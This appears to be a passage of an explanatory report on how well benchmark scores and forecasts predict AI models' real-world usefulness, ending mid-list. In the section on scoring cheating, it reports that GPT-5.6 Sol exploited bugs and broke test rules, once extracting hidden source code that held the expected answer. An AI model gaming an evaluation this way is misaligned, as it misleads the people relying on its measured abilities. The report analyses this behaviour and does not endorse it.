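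Average benchmark scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, to the computing power used in training. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict the overall score but not scores on individual tasks. This may be because single tasks improve in jumps at different times, and averaging over many tasks smooths the jumps out.

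Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods for predicting benchmark scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They split the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. An S-curve fitted directly to release dates had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for frontier models. Using training compute instead reduced the error to 11.9 points. The most accurate method, which used a combined ability score as an intermediate step, had an error of 8.2 points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so errors would probably be larger for forecasts a year ahead.

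They then forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks of AI agents. At about the same time, the forecasting site AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the survey's answers with the results, which serve for both sets of forecasts:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
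| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (main set) | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores are scaled so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 1 around December 2026, about a year after models did, although their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033 included the correct date. The actual score of 1.13 comes from five of the seven tasks.

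The survey's near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it combines forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. While it was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

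The respondents' uncertainty was about right, though. Of those who gave an 80% interval, 70% to 87% captured the outcome, depending on the benchmark, which is far better than the 2021 forecasters did on MATH and MMLU. AI Digest is running a similar survey for 2026, which can't be scored until the year ends.

Forecasts published later in 2025 were mostly too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions that Todd and others made for an expert panel. In August 2025, Todd predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, above the average expert's forecast, but the best model had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

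SWE-bench Verified is the main exception. The survey and Pimpale and colleagues both overestimated scores on it, as did *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the scenario predicted 85% for mid-2025, while the best model scored 74.5%. Across all the scenario's measurable predictions, including revenue and computing power, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. A July 2026 update raised that estimate to about 75%.

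Most forecasters who expected past rates of improvement to continue or slow a little guessed too low, while those who expected a sharp acceleration could still guess too high. There were fewer independent errors than benchmarks, because the same few models raised many of the scores in 2025 and 2026, and anyone who underestimated those models was wrong on several benchmarks at once.

### METR's time horizon

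METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids the 100% ceiling by measuring how hard a task a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's working time, and the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster.

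METR gets the horizon from a logit. For a task that takes an expert time t, it fits

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(h / t)

where p is the model's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls on longer tasks. At t = h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. With b = 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long, because the logit of 80% is ln 4. In practice, success depends on more than length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

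METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) summarizes the finding as a doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The long-run trend hardly moved, but the recent one became steeper:

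| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Both figures for the period since 2019 use the old estimates for the earliest models. The recent trend steepened partly because estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, for example, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. A forecaster's choice of starting year mattered more than the revision, and could change a one-year forecast by nearly a factor of five.

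Later measurements favored the faster trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Extending both of METR's original rates from that model gives:

| | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.4 hours | 6 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 4.8 hours | 24 hours |
| Best model measured | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

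The last figure is roughly one working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports it from METR's update of 20 November 2026 and adds that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The seven-month trend underestimated the figure by a factor of more than six, and the four-month trend by a factor of 1.7. The four-month trend did well for a forecast made a year and a half ahead, since horizons grew 40-fold in that time. But in early 2025 METR had only a year or so of models to support it, so a cautious forecaster could reasonably have preferred the seven-month trend, which had a longer record. According to Todd, most forecasts fell about halfway between the two rates.

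Even forecasts from early 2026 fell behind quickly. In mid-January, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence published a median forecast of about 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. By early March, it judged that forecast clearly too conservative. Todd reports that most of the expert panel expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, a level that models reached in April.

A related forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that by 2028 models would be able to do seven-minute tasks without writing out any reasoning, and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the September 2026 model at 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider plausible range of eight minutes to an hour, so even the lowest plausible value exceeds the 2028 forecast.

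METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would shrink together and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for instance because METR had given its harder tasks to better engineers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

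Horizon estimates for the best models are now very uncertain. METR (2026) reviewed its own modelling choices and estimated that correcting for noise in task lengths could lower these estimates by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

### Which series to extend

Forecasters often have several scores to choose from for the same model and benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no instructions, frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes the standard harness as neutral between companies.

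On the logit scale, those scores are 0.52 for the standard harness and 6.91 for the adapted one. The gap of 6.4 is larger than the whole gain from 1% to 62.7%, which is 5.1. More than a third of the benchmark remained to be gained on the standard harness, but there was almost no room left on the adapted one. OpenAI says its changes better match real use and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That may be a good reason to use the adapted score as a measure of the product, but adding it to a series that began with the standard harness mixes gains from the model with gains from the software around it.

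Neither score was easy to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in June. If the best score in March was 1%, extending the logit trend from March through June gives a forecast of 30% for early September. If it was 0.5%, the forecast is 42%. A difference of half a percentage point in March moves the forecast by 12 points because logits change very quickly near zero, so forecasts that start from scores this low should have very wide ranges.

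Pimpale and colleagues found a similar split on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. They therefore forecast January 2026 scores of 54% for simple harnesses and 87% for the best. They expected the best harnesses to reach 90% in March 2026 and simple ones to reach it in January 2028. The actual score of 80.9% should be compared with the best-harness forecast, since companies tune their harnesses before they report scores. That forecast was a little too high, whereas comparing the score with the simple-harness forecast would wrongly suggest that progress had been much faster than expected.

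Time horizons also vary by subject. METR (2026) reports that horizons for math are similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. It found similar exponential trends across subjects, so the software trend may roughly indicate the growth rate elsewhere, but not the level. If horizons double every four months, computer use by sight would take about 21 to 27 months to reach software's current level.

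Benchmark results can also depend on how evaluators score cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR usually counts them as failures, which puts Sol slightly below the 16 hours expected for June 2026 if horizons double every four months. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

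### Wrong curves, new training methods and saturation

Forecasts of benchmark scores can miss because the forecaster fitted the wrong curve, because developers changed how they train models, or because scores neared the test's maximum. A single miss is rarely enough to identify the cause, but each cause produces a different pattern in the data.

Fitting the wrong curve to benchmark scores produces forecasting errors even when progress is steady. For FrontierMath, extrapolating from the March data gave a September forecast of 63% with a straight line and 79% with a logit curve, a difference of 16 percentage points. Todd, who at first treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, cites the choice of curve as one reason for forecasting too low. The curve also needs the right maximum score. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum RE-Bench score of 1.67, while Epoch AI calculates a theoretical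 maximum of 1.82 from the limits on each task. Some survey respondents predicted scores above 1.82.

Equal proportional gains in time horizon do not always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models' horizons grew through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. If ability had improved at a constant rate, horizons should have grown more slowly after that. They grew at least as fast, so ability seems to have started improving faster.

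A change in training method shifts the trend on many benchmarks at once. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models that had improved through larger initial training runs, and warned that models trained to reason at length might progress faster. Their low forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with that warning. OpenAI's o3 is a clearer case. It raised FrontierMath's logit by 2.7 in a single step, while progress over the rest of 2025 added only 0.8 more. Forecasters who treated the jump as the new yearly rate would have predicted far too much progress. In January 2025 they would have done better to assume a one-time jump, perhaps followed by somewhat faster growth, but a single model gave them little evidence to choose between those possibilities.

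A common change in method can't explain why benchmarks moved so differently in the same year. Measured from o3's score of 71.7%, SWE-bench Verified gained 0.5 on the logit scale during 2025, while Cybench and OSWorld each gained 2.1. (OSWorld's figure is less certain, because a July update changed most of its tasks.)

Saturation probably doesn't explain the small gain on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubts that flawed problems capped scores at about 80%, since estimates of the error rate are between 5% and 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. Even with a ceiling of 90%, the gain would be only 0.8. Claude Opus 4.7 later reached 87.6%, so scores above 81% were possible. Epoch AI leaves open whether models still couldn't solve some of the problems or the result was chance.

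Saturation is easier to see on FrontierMath Tier 4, which has 41 problems. Solving 39 gives a logit of 2.97, solving 40 gives 3.69, and solving all 41 gives infinity. Near the top, one lucky answer raises the logit as much as two months of earlier progress did, so the logit method stops working just as a benchmark saturates.

METR's time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the length of its tasks limits what it can measure. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, when only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people that long. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its November update added longer tasks, yet *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks also cost more to time. In the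 January revision, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

Once models solve nearly all of a benchmark, testers usually replace it with a harder one, and scores drop back to near zero. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave models 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved all but one of the Tier 4 problems, solved two of the conjectures (3%). Forecasters can't use the Tier 4 trend to predict how fast that score will rise, because nobody has tested the earlier models on both sets. They could run a few of those models on the new problems to estimate the rate, but that won't work if the models all score zero.

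## Checking benchmark scores against real work

A forecaster who correctly predicts a benchmark score still doesn't know how much more work the model will get done. To find out, researchers have timed people with and without AI, asked owners of software projects whether they would accept AI-written changes, and given AI agents jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. Most of these studies measure how much models can do at one date. Such studies can also test how models rank or how fast the amount they can do grows, but most provide little evidence on either.

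### Developers timed with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most of the developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. The slowdown occurred even though the best models at the time could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified without help, as METR (2026) later pointed out.

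The trial measured how useful AI was to one kind of worker at one point in time. These developers probably had less to gain than most, since someone who knows a codebase very well can often fix a bug faster than they can explain it.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates, where a minus sign means that AI saved time:

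| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Comparing the first two rows gives a rough test of growth. Chance would not often produce a 37-point swing, but only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and both newer estimates are consistent with zero.

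METR calls the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five of them take nine hours each and the other five take two hours each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the two-hour tasks out of the study to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the measured saving is 10%.

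METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier for developers to turn down the study. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it estimated. As of February 2026, it was redesigning the study.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. A program grades the model's fix by running tests. In real projects, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code.

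METR first compared test results with reviewers' judgments in August 2025, on 18 tasks much larger than typical SWE-bench bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests about 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready to merge.

For the larger review in March 2026, METR hired four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 patches written for 95 bugs by five AI models released between June 2024 and September 2025, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

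METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

That is strong evidence about the level, at least for small bug fixes where the model gets only one attempt. Human developers normally get comments and revise their patches. METR thinks better prompting or feedback could fix many of the rejected patches.

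The review also found differences between models that the test scores missed. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 bugs and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of bugs on which the model passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, while the number of accepted patches hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more bugs than Opus 4, but most of its improvement was in code quality, which maintainers care about and the tests don't measure.

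METR found that the acceptance rate rose by 9.6 fewer points a year than the test score (standard error 5.5). It treats this as weak evidence of slower growth because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only record-setting models are included.

Even if the difference is real, it doesn't mean that acceptance fell as a share of the test score, which is what matters for a forecast. The trend in test scores was about 28 points a year, and corrected acceptance averaged about 57% of the test score. If that ratio had stayed constant, acceptance would have gained 16 points a year, or 12 fewer than the tests. The measured shortfall was 9.6 points, so the ratio, if anything, improved slightly. Five models are too few to establish that, but a forecaster who multiplied the test trend by slightly more than half would have predicted acceptance reasonably well over this period.

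### Freelance projects and office tasks

The most pessimistic figures come from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025. It has 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients, including product animations, architectural plans, small games and data dashboards. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, and half took less than 11.5 hours.

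Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded on four. Agents often delivered incomplete work, files that wouldn't open, or products that looked amateurish.

The index measures the level well, because clients had paid for this work. Its success rate was nearly useless for ranking the six agents tested, which had between two and six successes each. A finer score based on comparing pairs of deliverables did separate them, and newer models scored higher on it. The agents are all from 2025, so the 2.5% shouldn't be read as describing the models of late 2026.

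AI did much better on OpenAI's GDPval, published a month earlier. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's output with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%.

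GPT-5 matched a professional on well over a third of the paid work in GDPval, but on less than 2% of a set of freelance projects. Some of this gap is explained by length, as GDPval tasks are shorter, taking a person about seven hours on average. GDPval also supplies the context in the prompt and asks for one document or spreadsheet, while a freelance project may need a dozen files in different formats that must be consistent with each other. Estimates of the share of "real work" AI can do therefore depend on which work is tested.

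GDPval offers evidence on all three questions. It ranks models, scores their performance and has been rerun as new ones came out. OpenAI reported a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, up from 38.8% for a model released four months earlier. But OpenAI designed the test and reports its own models' results. Winning a side-by-side comparison also doesn't mean that a client can use the work, and the expert graders agreed with one another only about 71% of the time. METR suspects that an AI-graded version of GDPval overstates usefulness in the same way that SWE-bench does.

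### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies can observe something that outsiders can't, namely what happens when skilled people hand agents thousands of real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, measures how coding agents are doing in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

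| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures show both level and growth for work that somebody wanted done, but they don't rank models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to improved capability alone.

The overall success rate could depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they learned to send four monitoring jobs for every serving job, it would rise to 68% with no change in the agents. A change in the mix can also lower the rate, because people who trust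 their agents more may hand over harder work.

Applying METR's time-horizon formula to the percentages in the table gives a rough comparison with METR's benchmark. By this estimate, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time rose from around 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. In METR's tests, it doubles about every four months. The time horizons themselves differ much more, since METR's tasks give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 40 hours, nearly 20 times the October figure. The March figure is uncertain because it is below the shortest task length in the table, and researchers don't use the strongest model for everything.

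Researchers' opinions were mixed. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI by almost 40 percentage points, so answers like this are better evidence that people like the tools than of how much time the tools save.

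EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 50% the previous fall to 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the code. Yet in October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. Looking for acceleration is a fairly demanding test of growth because it measures results instead of activity.

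The two Google figures are compatible. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher works at most 1.4 times as fast. If checking the new code takes up half the time saved, the speedup falls to about 1.2 times. If experiments are waiting for chips, faster coding may not produce the next model any sooner. But DeepMind's position may have shifted since. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

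In a November assessment that The Rundown AI describes, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on tasks with clear goals (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the result as a sign that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help. But METR measured improvement with an index of benchmark scores. The result is evidence that AI helps Anthropic raise those scores faster, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement reaches users. The assessment also had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

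### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A test covers only what its writer thought to check. Maintainers in METR's review rejected patches for ignoring the project's style, being needlessly long or breaking other code. Most of these expectations are not in the bug report, and an employee learns them over months.

Unstated requirements often made scores too low rather than too high on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Automated checks flagged 286 tasks, then agents investigated each one and five engineers reviewed it. The agents found 200 broken tasks (27% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34%).

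Many broken tasks had hidden tests that required details missing from the prompt, so correct solutions failed. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

The audit makes the top score look odd. Frontier models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the top score meant passing 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the best model passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose main problem was something else, such as requirements it had no fair way of knowing.

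Models may guess well from the conventions in nearby code. They may also have seen the projects' later code in training and reproduced details from it, or the engineers may have been too strict. The score doesn't distinguish these explanations, which would have different implications for a private codebase that no model has seen.

### Reliability over many steps

Longer jobs give a model more chances to fail, just as longer lists did in Paulsen's tests. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%.

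This effect hurts users at first, then quickly helps them. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only four points between the two models, while the share of finished jobs more than doubled. Someone who extrapolates from the single-step score could easily underestimate the gain in finished jobs.

Agents finish more long tasks than they would if errors simply compounded. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks of two to four hours. If a task twice as long were like two such tasks in a row, they would finish 0.46 × 0.46 = 21% of the longer ones, but they finish 35%. The agents may notice and repair some of their mistakes, or some kinds of task may be easy at any length.

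Giving a model several attempts at each task helps show whether it fails because it is unreliable or because it can't do the task. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its failures had been random, with every task equally likely to be solved on each attempt, four attempts would have solved about 96%. So most of its failures were on tasks it couldn't do, at least within four attempts. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, which means nearly all its first-attempt failures were on tasks it could sometimes do. A user benefits from four attempts only if there is an easy way to tell which one worked.

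### The time it takes to check

Someone usually has to read what the agent produced. Suppose a task takes a person H hours by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time is

c + (1 − p) × H

so the agent saves time only when c is less than p × H.

If a person can do a task in three hours, using an agent might take one hour of instructing and checking, plus the full three hours if the agent fails. At the 23% success rate of March 2026, the expected time is 3.3 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. At October's 46%, it is 2.6 hours, a saving of 13%. Doubling the success rate therefore turns a small loss into a small gain. Time spent instructing, checking and redoing failed work may be one reason developers with quite capable tools were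 19% slower in 2025.

The formula gives failed attempts no value, which understates the agent's usefulness, and leaves out failures that the reviewer misses, which overstates it. It also uses a fixed checking time. If checking took only ten minutes, the agent would have been worth using in March too. Monitoring a training run needs roughly that short a check, because a person can look at an alert and see whether it is real, but code that will serve millions of users takes longer to review.

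Better models don't necessarily reduce the work of checking their output, because they produce more of it and it is harder to check. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners, in which much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. The same shift has happened in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated results in October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

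### Tuning and exposure

Companies choose what to train on and know which benchmarks customers look at, so a model can get better at fixing bugs in popular Python projects without improving as much at work on a bank's payment system. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified mostly tests simple bugs in a few well-known projects, and questions whether the results carry over to closed-source code.

Tuning doesn't have to involve the test items. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, it added a message with instructions to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it didn't optimize this message for the test, and Codex includes similar text, so users get some of the benefit. But Astra's 5.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the main version of FrontierCode may be partly due to the message.

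A more specific problem is *exposure*, where the test items or their answers may be in the training data. SWE-bench bugs come from public projects whose fixes have been online for years. OpenAI concluded that, because of exposure and design flaws, SWE-bench Verified scores no longer meaningfully measured software development ability.

A striking pair of scores seems to measure this effect. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Because older vulnerabilities might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months:

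| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

The new version may also be harder, so the table doesn't show that memory accounted for all 61 points Astra lost. The new version has 20 serious vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web page code, and success means getting the browser to run any code the attacker likes. OpenAI says some of the vulnerabilities may not permit this. If five of the 20 were impossible to exploit this way, Astra's 39% on the whole set would be 52% on the other 15.

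Sol's 5.5% is also misleadingly low. OpenAI attributes the score to a limit of 300 turns, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The test used only 20 vulnerabilities, so drawing them from a different three months could plausibly have moved Astra's score by 20 points in either direction.

Astra also discovered and used two vulnerabilities during the test that nobody had reported, which is direct evidence that it wasn't just remembering. To measure the effect of exposure properly, a tester would need old and new vulnerabilities of matched difficulty, or a model whose training ended before the old ones became public. If that model scored equally well on both sets, newer models' lower scores on the new set would be due to exposure.

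The two tests do show that a perfect score on the original doesn't prove that a model has mastered the skill. Astra led Sol by a factor of 1.3 on the old test and at least 3.4 on the new one, so the saturated benchmark made the newer model look like a smaller advance than it was.

### The case for taking scores seriously

Models that do better on one test usually do better on others, including tests built from real work, which is a good reply to much of the criticism of benchmarks. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, Astra outscores Sol on all of the more than 30 capability tests that list scores for both. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, but it would have been hard to find so many that favored Astra if the gains had come only from tuning for particular tests.

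The size of the improvement is far less consistent than its direction. OpenAI gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| Internal database migration | 42.7% | 63.9% | 21.2 |
| Internal data science | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 |
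| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

The September 2026 model was much better than its predecessor at moving databases but about the same at design work. Buyers could not have predicted this difference from the mathematics score.

Rankings of different companies' models carry over only partly from one benchmark to another. Claude Opus 5 came last of five models on FrontierMath Tier 4, with 73.2%, but third on AutomationBench. Claude Fable 5 tied for second on the mathematics test and came last on AutomationBench. Even between two coding tests, the gap between the same models can vary widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 0.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE and 38.8 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

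Averaging many tests into one index reduces this noise, and an index is probably the best single guide for someone who knows nothing about the job. But its scale is arbitrary. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 61.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 58.7 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed Astra at 53 and Flash at 41. The order was the same, but the gap had grown from 2.5 points to 12 within a month, presumably because the index had changed. Readers can use an index like this to judge with some confidence which model is better, but not how much better, which a growth forecast requires.

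Models with equal index scores can also differ in practice. Artificial Analysis gave both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra an index score of 53, but Argon used an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra used 27,000. A task cost $1.99 on Argon with a 50% launch discount, or $3.98 without it, compared with $3.26 on Astra. Google had released Argon only to selected users at that point, so few outsiders could check whether the two models were equally good to work with.

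Defenders also argue that use lags behind capability for reasons mostly unrelated to the model. A company has to give the agent access to its systems, teach staff what to delegate and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Until it does, usage and productivity gains can stay low even if the model could do far more. METR makes a similar argument about its own merge review, declining to call the gap a limit on capability. The developers who turned down $50 an hour rather than work without AI are also evidence for this view. Some of them may have been wrong about how much time they saved, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

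Without a limit, the slow-adoption argument could explain away any gap between benchmark scores and real work. If slow adoption is the cause, people should get steadily more out of the same model as they learn to use it. None of these studies kept the model fixed while its users gained experience. The ten developers who returned to METR's trial had newer tools and several more months of practice, and either could explain their improvement.

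## Building a forecast of usable capability

Many of the largest misses in AI forecasting came from choices that forecasters could have examined in advance, such as which series to extend, from which year and along what curve. A procedure that brings those choices into the open has six steps:

1. Name the task and the pass mark.
2. Collect past measurements of usable capability, and pair each one with the same model's headline figure.
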